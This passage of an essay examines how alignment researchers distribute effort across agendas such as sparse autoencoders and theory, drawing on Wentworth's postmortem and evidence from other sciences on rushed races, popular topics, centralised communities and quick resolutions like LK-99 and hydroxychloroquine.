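|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | 10–50 | 17 | 44 |
| Control | 9 | 5 | 22 |
| Developmental interpretability | 10 or more | 4 | 14 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Brain-like AGI safety | 1 | 3 | 6 |

Every agenda in the table has more outputs in 2025, but the reviewers also searched harder. According to *Methodology*, the review grew from about 300 links to about 800. SAE outputs were about 6% of the links in both years, so by this measure SAE work grew no faster than the rest of the list. The learning-theoretic agenda's share fell from 1.7% to 0.8%.

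Some categories also changed. The 2024 entry on control covered mainly Redwood Research, while the 2025 entry covers everyone working on it, and developmental interpretability became part of a broader heading on how models learn. The same work can appear under several agendas. Staff numbers and outputs can also diverge widely. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", the ordinary training that makes models helpful and harmless, but lists only 18 outputs for it. The previous edition's estimate was over 1,000, and half of those people probably didn't leave within a year.

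Funding was more uneven than staffing. For 2023–24, the 2024 edition listed $6.4 million in publicly announced funding for control and $123,000 for the learning-theoretic agenda. Control had about fifty times the announced funding with three times the staff. These figures leave out what companies spend on their own teams, which may be most of the money behind SAEs.

### Wentworth's postmortem

In December 2024 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, published *The Field of AI Alignment*, which he called a postmortem. He argued that most alignment researchers work on problems because they are easy, even if solving them would do little for humanity's survival. He compared them to the drunk in an old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

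His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate and gets small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him.

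This kind of selection can leave most researchers working on easier problems even if nobody prefers them. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easier one. Each year, 70% of those on the hard problem leave the field, as do 20% of those on the easier one. After three years, about one person remains on the hard problem and about 26 on the easier one.

Wentworth also gives a psychological explanation. A third newcomer, Carol, briefly wonders how to do without trustworthy sensors altogether. When she sees no way to start within a few seconds, she turns back to something easier and later finds a justification, such as that the easier version is a useful step. Wentworth thinks people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc are less likely to do this because they can see ways into the problem. He thinks the field recruits too few of them because it relies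 on university effective altruism clubs. He would recruit physicists and give them a community mostly separate from the existing one.

The essay explains why most researchers would work on the wrong problems, but Wentworth takes it as given that they do. He refers doubters to other posts and says that convincing them is not his goal. He also concedes that under his selection model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

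His model also gives research waves a limited role. Alice gives up because the problem is too hard for her, and she would have done so even if no popular agenda had existed, so a popular agenda gains people who had already given up on the hard problem. A wave could still make matters worse by giving Carol an easy alternative, or by leading funders to expect the same steady output from everybody. But visible progress doesn't guarantee popularity. Bob's agenda, debate, had only six outputs in the 2025 edition, the same number as the learning-theoretic agenda.

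The survey also counts the agendas that might help with each of several difficult problems, which is closer to Wentworth's concern. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) lists 24 agendas for specifying human values and six for building a powerful system that accepts correction or shutdown. These counts rest on the reviewers' guesses about what each agenda would achieve if it succeeded. They show that effort is uneven, but not which problem most needs another researcher.

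### Few new ideas, or too much of one?

Another complaint is that the many new research groups have brought hardly any new agendas, and that nearly everyone is working on near-term problems or on ideas at least five years old. One suggested reason is that newcomers can join an existing agenda instead of inventing one, as the first people in the field had to. If so, a wave may keep people from inventing new agendas, and no survey would detect the loss.

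At least one recent agenda, emergent misalignment, attracted many people while SAE research was still large, so the older wave did not prevent a new one. It grew from the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more generally. In 2025, Arb Research described it as a new agenda and listed 17 outputs on it. But a surprising experiment that anyone can repeat spreads easily, so this case is weak evidence about the prospects of a slow theoretical idea.

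People may also join popular agendas because they defer too much. Four of the 17 experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 thought that many people in the field don't think enough for themselves. One of them, Daniel Filan, criticised newcomers for looking for the approved way to get involved. The interviewer did not choose a representative sample, and no one from MIRI, whose staff hold some of the least popular views, was available.

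Google DeepMind made the more specific judgement that SAEs did not justify the field's level of investment, based on disappointing comparisons with simpler methods. This supports the claim that too many people were working on SAEs, but it does not show that neglected agendas lost researchers to SAEs, because the most obvious alternative for an SAE researcher was another kind of interpretability.

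### Newcomers and hard problems

A defender of waves can reply that waves enlarge the field. Interpretability offers beginners many ready-made projects, and free collections of trained SAEs let them start without much computing power. The number of technical researchers roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so popular topics could grow without taking anyone from small ones. The learning-theoretic agenda had an estimated two people in 2023 and three in 2024, and brain-like AGI safety had an estimated one in both years.

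These numbers rule out a mass departure from those two agendas, but not crowding out, because each agenda might have had ten people if the newcomers had spread out more. Newcomers can also harm the neglected agendas if they compete with them for grants and experienced supervisors.

Small agendas may also be small because they are hard to advance. Alice's story fits this explanation as well as it fits Wentworth's. Some researchers doubt that these agendas would help even if more people worked on them. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that purely theoretical projects had not worked well in the past and that he expected the same of current ones, including infrabayesianism (which is central to the learning-theoretic agenda) and Wentworth's research. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's theoretical work on the grounds that there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment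 on at the time, but he thought the best work to do now was all empirical.

Part of the disagreement is about which work is neglected. Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt told the same interviewer that the field should do more black-box evaluation relative to mechanistic interpretability. Black-box evaluation tests a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Cotra thought it could provide up to 85% of what was needed, and that people hoped for 100% from interpretability but had no traction on it. She and Wentworth could therefore agree that interpretability had too many people but disagree sharply about what those people should work on instead.

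Arb Research's counts for 2025 add up to 183 outputs on evaluations, 202 on interpretability and 65 on theory, with some work counted more than once. Evaluations, which Cotra and Greenblatt favoured, grew into a very large area despite the SAE wave, while theory, which Wentworth favours, stayed small. One would expect this if tractability affects an area's growth more than competition from a particular wave does, but also if Wentworth is right that the field prefers easy problems.

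### Where did SAE researchers go?

SAE researchers should have had trouble moving to other work if waves trap people, but not if their skills carry over. Nobody seems to have tracked the whole group, but the surveys' lists of names provide a small sample.

The 2024 edition of Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety named ten people under SAEs. Three of them, Neel Nanda, Samuel Marks and Lee Sharkey, are among those named in the review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), which covers an agenda that applies simple tools such as probes and steering to concrete safety problems. The page gives an estimate of 30–60 full-time-equivalent researchers for the agenda. Two more of the ten, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Arthur Conmy, co-wrote one of the agenda's three listed outputs, DeepMind's essay on its new approach.

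But most of the ten were still publishing on SAEs. Seven of them, including all five who appear under pragmatic interpretability, have work listed in *Sparse Coding* for the same year. Some of these papers criticise SAEs, and others probably report work from before DeepMind's announcement. Together with the higher staff estimate for 2025, this suggests that the departure had only begun by the end of that November.

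Some evidence also suggests that skills carry over to other work. Hoagy Cunningham and Trenton Bricken were first authors on the two papers that started the wave, and both later co-wrote the auditing game in which teams looked for a model's hidden goal. Some teams used SAEs, so the project applied the wave's tools to a question closer to safety.

All these moves were to neighbouring work. None of the ten appears to have left for agent foundations or another small theoretical agenda, although the lists name only a few people per agenda and could easily miss such a move. If SAE researchers mostly stay in interpretability when the wave ends, they probably would have worked there without it, and neglected theory would have lost few people. But the ten are prominent and established, and the beginners the wave attracted are the most likely to have had different careers without it.

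A better test would be to take everyone who published on SAEs in 2024, look up what they had worked on in the two years before, and compare them with researchers who started at the same time but did not work on SAEs. This would give rough estimates of the 50, 40 and 10 in the first example, but not of *x*, which Wentworth and his critics disagree about most.

### Do large fields stop noticing new work?

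A wave could also take attention from neglected ideas without drawing researchers away from them, if people have so much to read that they stop looking at unfamiliar work. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) tested this across science by comparing years in which a subject produced few papers with years in which it produced many. The analysis covered 1.8 billion citations and about 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014, sorted into 241 subjects.

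They expected large fields to favour established work for two reasons. Overloaded readers make sense of a new paper by relating it to papers they already know, which puts unfamiliar ideas at a disadvantage. And when many new ideas arrive at once, they compete for attention before any can spread.

The citations fitted these predictions. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7%, and the share of the less-cited half of papers had fallen from 43.7% to just over 20%. Estimates across all subjects show a similar change:

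| | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the rankings of the 50 most-cited papers in successive years | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper from 1980 to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years | Under 1 year |
| Share of new papers that disrupt earlier work | 49% | 13% |

A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on.

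Large fields are also often old, and an old field may have a stable list of classics because it has found good ones. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans separated the effects of size and age by comparing each subject with itself and adjusting for the year. With these controls, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. The unadjusted figures in the table imply a rise of about 0.25, so size seems to explain only around a third of the pattern. The study is observational, and Chu and Evans say they can't rule out other causes.

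Alignment is near the small end of their scale. The 2025 survey has about 800 links for a year, and the list of classics still changes in a field with 1,000 papers a year. At the 20% annual growth that *Methodology* reports, alignment would take about 14 years to reach 10,000 papers a year. On these figures, the field is too small for the number of papers alone to hide new ideas.

But alignment researchers also read and cite general machine learning, and artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data, so they may be as overloaded as readers in any large field. Ideas in alignment also seem to spread more as they do in large fields (the right-hand column of the table) than in small ones. SAEs became a major topic within months of the first papers, and emergent misalignment within a year, whereas a successful paper in a small field typically took nine years.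 Online forums and preprints have sped up the spread of ideas since 1980, which may explain the difference. If that isn't the explanation, a neglected agenda that needs years to win readers could be at a disadvantage even if it never loses a researcher to a wave.

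## What does evidence from other sciences show about crowded, fast research?

Nobody has measured whether crowding makes alignment research worse, but researchers have measured something similar in work on proteins, genes and drugs, where they can check thousands of published results against an outside standard.

### Do races lower quality?

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) models how scientists decide when to publish if rivals are working on the same problem. Taking more time improves the result but gives a rival more chance to publish first. Important problems attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will do their poorest work on them.

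Hill and Stein tested this on 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, each the first of its kind. The database calculates or verifies several measures of a structure's quality that do not depend on the protein's importance. They combined three of these measures into an index: the finest detail the X-ray data can show, how well the proposed structure fits data that the scientists set aside, and the number of implausible angles in the protein chain.

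They also needed a measure of importance that scientists could have known beforehand, so they predicted each structure's citations from facts such as the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers on the protein. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 3.8 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th percentile, which had a rate of about 6%. Teams finished the higher-ranked structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

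Important proteins might simply be harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the protein, a good predictor of difficulty, shrank the quality gap by only about a tenth. A better check used structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to cover many kinds of protein. They publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other labs, so they have less reason to race. If difficulty explained the whole gap, their quality should fall just as much on important proteins. It fell by 0.26 standard deviations, while quality in other labs fell by 0.65, so the part due to competition is about

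0.65 − 0.26 = 0.39 standard deviations

This subtraction assumes that hidden difficulty rises equally with importance in both groups. That could be wrong, because the structural-genomics groups worked on smaller and less studied proteins. But if those groups also raced a little, 0.39 is too low.

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those who read that a rival was very likely said they would finish in 11 months, while those who read that a rival was unlikely said 17 months. The first group planned only 3.4% fewer quality checks, according to a rough score based on six yes–maybe–no questions. Saving a third of the time would be worth such a small reduction in checks, but people may cut more corners in a real race than they admit in a survey. A larger survey in other fields gave broadly similar results, although fewer than one in ten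 of the invited scientists responded.

Hill and Stein found in *Scooped!* that biologists overestimate how much losing a race will harm them, so they may hurry more than they need to.

Later teams closed about 75% of the quality gap by producing better versions of the same structures, but the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. It usually required new crystals and a new experiment, so it cost nearly as much as the original work. Using a figure of $120,000 per structure, Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3–6.6 billion since 1971. The lower figure is more believable as a cost of rushing, because the upper one includes every repeated structure, even those no better than the original.

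Rushing does much less harm if later researchers can add to the first result without redoing it. Hill and Stein give the example of an ornithologist who surveyed egg proteins from more than 700 bird species. If he had rushed and published only half of them, someone else could have added the rest. Some alignment work can be extended in this way. For example, a researcher can add 50 datasets to Kantamneni's probing comparison without repeating the first 113. But if a team trains a model on contaminated data, the next team has to train it again.

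In the model, rivals are also useful at the start, because several teams raise the chance that somebody gets a difficult project going. Once one team has done so, the others mostly add pressure to finish early. Structural biologists once had an informal rule for this situation, which was to leave a protein alone if someone else had already grown crystals of it. The rule broke down as the field grew.

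### Do popular topics collect false claims?

A research topic's popularity could make published claims about it less reliable in two ways. Competition might tempt researchers to adjust their data or statistics until they get a positive result. Even if everyone is careful, a false claim that many teams test has more chances to pass by luck.

Pfeiffer and Hoffmann (2009) tried to measure both effects in *Large-Scale Assessment of the Effect of Popularity on the Reliability of Research*. They used software to extract more than 60,000 statements about over 30,000 different yeast protein interactions from titles and abstracts. They then looked for the same interactions in the results of large automated experiments. These experiments produce many errors, but they test nearly every pair of proteins, whether or not researchers find it interesting.

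Let *P₁* and *P₂* be how often the two proteins appear in the literature. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann fitted the equation

ln(odds of confirmation) = a + b × ln(P₁ × P₂)

When they counted each interaction once, *b* was −0.20. If both proteins become ten times as popular, *P₁* × *P₂* grows a hundredfold, so the odds of confirmation are multiplied by 100^(−0.20), or about 0.40. When they counted every statement separately, *b* was only −0.02, and the same increase in popularity multiplies the odds by 0.91. The first calculation reflects the effect of repeated testing, and the second reflects the reliability of individual statements. Most of the drop in the odds therefore seems to come from the number of attempts, with individual researchers becoming only slightly less reliable.

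The automated experiments confirmed about 8% of interactions that appeared fewer than three times in the literature, and up to 40% of those that appeared more than 50 times. Although a crowded field may produce more false claims, the claims its researchers keep repeating are more likely to be true. This is a reason to distrust a single positive result for a popular alignment method and to take a much-repeated result more seriously.

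The main weakness is the standard of comparison, a set of automated experiments that can't detect some kinds of interaction and failed to confirm most of even the best-known ones. Popular proteins may also have many real interactions that occur only under special conditions, which these experiments would miss. Pfeiffer and Hoffmann acknowledge that this could explain part of the decline.

### Why early results contradict each other

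A fast field may also produce its most misleading results first. In *Early extreme contradictory estimates may appear in published research*, Ioannidis and Trikalinos (2005) studied this using 44 meta-analyses of links between genes and diseases, where studies are usually quick, and 37 of randomised trials of medical treatments, which usually take longer. A meta-analysis combines all the studies on a question. For each meta-analysis, they added the studies in order of publication and noted when the most extreme results appeared.

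In genetics, the first comparison between studies included the most favourable result anyone would ever publish more often (22 cases) than the least favourable (10 cases). At the second comparison, the least favourable result appeared more often (15 cases) than the most favourable (5 cases). The disagreement between genetic studies then shrank over time. The clinical trials did not show this pattern.

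Ioannidis and Trikalinos call this the Proteus phenomenon, after the shape-changing Greek god. They suggest that controversy attracts both investigators and editors. A striking claim is easy to publish, and so is a striking refutation once the claim is out.

Suppose a method has no effect, five teams test it, and only the best result gets published. On average, that result will be 1.16 standard errors above the truth. If five more teams then test the method and only the worst result gets published, that result will on average be 1.16 standard errors below the truth. Readers see a reversal, but the refutation is on average as far from the truth as the original claim.

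The comparison can't show that speed was responsible, because trials also differ from genetic studies in other ways. Trials test a specific treatment on patients recruited for the purpose, while the genetic studies looked back at existing cases, often to find new hypotheses. The counts are also small. Still, the pattern is a reason not to assume that the second paper in a dispute is right. For steering with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), for example, the results of a fair comparison might well fall between those of AxBench and Arad's rebuttal.

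### Who agrees with whom

Later studies can correct early mistakes only if they can reach different results. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, tested whether a claim's chance of replicating depends on who confirmed it. They collected 51,292 published claims that a drug increases or decreases the expression of a particular gene, and compared them with a large set of experiments performed by robots. They counted a claim as replicated if the robots' experiments showed an effect in the same direction.

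Chance alone would produce a match about half the time. Among effects that the robots observed consistently, claims with little support (usually a single paper) replicated 19% more often than chance, and the best-supported claims, with about seven papers each, replicated 45.5% more often than chance. Repeatedly confirmed claims were therefore more reliable, as they were for the yeast proteins.

Danchev and colleagues then took 2,493 claims with support from several papers and measured how centralised the research on each one was. Research is centralised if a few people are authors of most of the papers, and decentralised if authorship is spread evenly. Going from the least to the most centralised multiplied the odds of replication by 0.36. If a claim from a decentralised community had a 75% chance of replicating, its odds would be 3 to 1. For a highly centralised community they would be

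3 × 0.36 = 1.08

which is a chance of 52%, barely better than a coin toss. Danchev and colleagues estimate that even a widely supported claim is about as likely to replicate as a single-paper claim if only a centralised community has studied it.

Pairs of papers that shared an author agreed on the direction of an effect 98.9% of the time, compared with 88.9% for pairs without a shared author. Since centralised claims replicated less often, some of that extra agreement probably came from researchers confirming their own results.

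This evidence is observational. Independent teams may prefer to study strong effects, which replicate easily, so spreading the same research among more teams might help less than the odds suggest. The robots' data are also noisy, and the test checks only the direction of an effect, not its size.

A crowded field can still be decentralised, for example if a hundred people work in twenty groups with their own tools. A field of ten people isn't crowded, but their work isn't independent if they co-author papers and share software. Danchev's evidence suggests that Kantamneni's repetition of the probing tests with another group's SAEs should count for more than another test on Gemma Scope, which all the main negative studies used.

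### LK-99: rejected in under four weeks

On 22 July 2023, a Korean team claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and temperatures up to 127 °C. Superconductors carry electric current without resistance, but those known at the time worked at ordinary pressure only below about −123 °C. The team published a recipe that needed only common ingredients and three or four days of heating, and laboratories around the world began trying it within days.

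The early evidence was mixed. One theoretical analysis suggested that the compound's structure might help superconductivity. Videos showed fragments partly floating above a magnet, and the chance of a successful replication briefly reached 60% on a prediction market. But ordinary magnetic materials can also partly float, and many of the videos turned out to be fake.

Measurements of electrical resistance settled whether LK-99 was a room-temperature superconductor. The recipe also produces copper sulphide as an impurity, and researchers showed that its resistance changes sharply at about 104 °C, which could explain the sudden drop in resistance that had looked like superconductivity. Then, on 11 August, Pascal Puphal's team reported growing pure crystals of the compound, which were insulators, the opposite of superconductors. By mid-August more than 15 laboratories had looked for superconductivity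 without finding it, and specialists agreed that LK-99 was not a room-temperature superconductor.

The pure crystals mattered more than another attempt at the recipe would have, because laboratories that followed the recipe could all end up with the same impurity. Puphal's team avoided that impurity by making the material in a different way. The Korean team could still say that its own samples were better, and it declined to provide one until a journal had finished its review. But its claim was about a particular compound, which others could test without its help.

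### Hydroxychloroquine: many small trials and a large one

Research on COVID-19 treatments was just as urgent but much less efficient. On 20 March 2020, Didier Raoult's group in Marseille reported on hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug. After six days, 70% of the 20 treated patients had no detectable virus, compared with 12.5% of the 16 untreated patients. The group had not assigned the treatment at random, and it had left out six other treated patients, including three who went to intensive care and one who died. Eight days after the report, the US regulator authorised emergency use of the drug in hospitals.

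Many research teams then started their own trials. In 2021, Cathrine Axfors and colleagues pooled 26 randomised trials of hydroxychloroquine with 10,012 patients. Two large trials, RECOVERY in Britain and the World Health Organization's Solidarity, accounted for 6,569 of these patients. The other 24 trials averaged 143 each.

A trial of that size can say very little about deaths. Suppose a quarter of patients die without the drug, and the trial divides 143 people equally between the drug and ordinary care. The margin of error for the difference in death rates is then

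1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 / 71.5) = 14 percentage points

A drug that reduced deaths from 25% to 20% would save many lives, but this trial would usually miss the effect.

RECOVERY began assigning patients to hydroxychloroquine on 25 March 2020. Within 28 days, 27.0% of the 1,561 patients who received the drug had died, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 who received only ordinary care. Allowing for chance, the drug's true effect on deaths was between a reduction of 0.7 percentage points and an increase of 4.6, which rules out any large benefit. On 5 June, eleven weeks after the Marseille report, the investigators announced that the drug did not work. On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a steroid, did reduce deaths, so the trial was able to detect a treatment that worked.

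The 24 smaller trials had 3,443 patients in total. If they had all used RECOVERY's rules and had the same death rate, their combined margin of error would have been about 2.9 percentage points, close to RECOVERY's 2.7. So having too few patients was less of a problem than splitting them among trials with different doses, different kinds of patients and different measures of success. A research wave can have the same problem if twenty groups each run a small test and nobody can combine the results.

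A large sample doesn't help if the data are bad. On 22 May 2020, a medical journal published an analysis, reportedly of about 96,000 patients' records, that linked hydroxychloroquine to more deaths. The World Health Organization paused its own trial of the drug. The journal retracted the paper on 4 June, after three of its authors could not verify the data. RECOVERY's result was convincing because the trial combined a large sample with random assignment. But the result applied only to hospital patients, so other trials had to test whether the drug prevented infection or helped people earlier in the illness.

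### Three conditions for a quick answer

Researchers got a clear answer within three months on both LK-99 and hydroxychloroquine in hospital patients. In each case, they had a precise claim, a test that specialists already accepted, and a good chance of detecting the effect if it existed. Alignment questions vary greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

| Question | Sharp claim? | Accepted test? | Enough statistical power? |
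|---|---|---|---|
| Does the CCS loss single out what a model knows? | Yes | Yes, a counterexample refutes it | Not needed for a proof |
| Do SAE probes beat linear probes on labelled data? | Yes | Yes, accuracy on new examples | Yes, with enough datasets |
| Does debate help a judge? | Only for a stated task, judge and baseline | Yes, if the right answers are known | Often too few models |
| Does a model fail less than once in 100,000 uses? | Yes, for stated uses | Yes, if people can recognise a failure | Only with a huge sample |
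| Are SAE latents the model's own concepts? | Not yet | No | More data alone won't help |
| Will an oversight method work on much more capable systems? | Rarely | No | No such systems to sample |

A claim is sharp if it is clear what would prove it wrong. The Korean team's claim was sharp because they named a compound, a recipe and a temperature. Finding questions in alignment are usually sharp in this sense, and comparison questions can be once someone names the models, the task and the rival method. "Debate works" is not sharp, which is partly why early null results and later successes could both be correct.

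Specialists also have to accept the test before they see the result. Physicists already knew that a superconductor must have zero resistance and expel magnetic fields, and researchers agreed that deaths were a good measure of whether a COVID-19 treatment worked. Alignment researchers similarly agree on how to test whether a method detects properties they can label, such as whether a request is harmful. They don't agree on how to test whether a latent is a real concept, or on which results today would predict success on future systems. Auditing games come closer to an agreed test, though researchers may still dispute what a planted goal implies about real ones.

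Statistical power is the easiest condition to overlook. In a study of highly cited medical research, Ioannidis (2005) found that randomised trials were smaller if later research contradicted them or found weaker effects. Alignment researchers can often run thousands of prompts cheaply, so their samples look large. But ten thousand prompts on one model mostly give a precise answer about that model. Suppose a method's benefit varies between models with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and between prompts with a standard deviation of 50. With *m* models and 10,000 prompts in total, the margin of error for the average benefit is

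1.96 × √(5²/m + 50²/10,000)

The uncertainty is about 10 percentage points with one model, 4.5 with five and 2.2 with 25, even though the number of prompts is the same. Elasky's test of critics used five pairs of models, so the average benefit remains very uncertain.

Measuring rare failures takes much larger samples. If a system passes *n* independent tests without failing, researchers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To show a rate below 0.003%, the level Redwood's injury filter reached on ordinary prompts, they would need about 100,000 tests without a failure. That is feasible for a filter on short stories but much harder if every test is a week of autonomous work. Even a perfect record would be weak evidence about situations unlike the tests.
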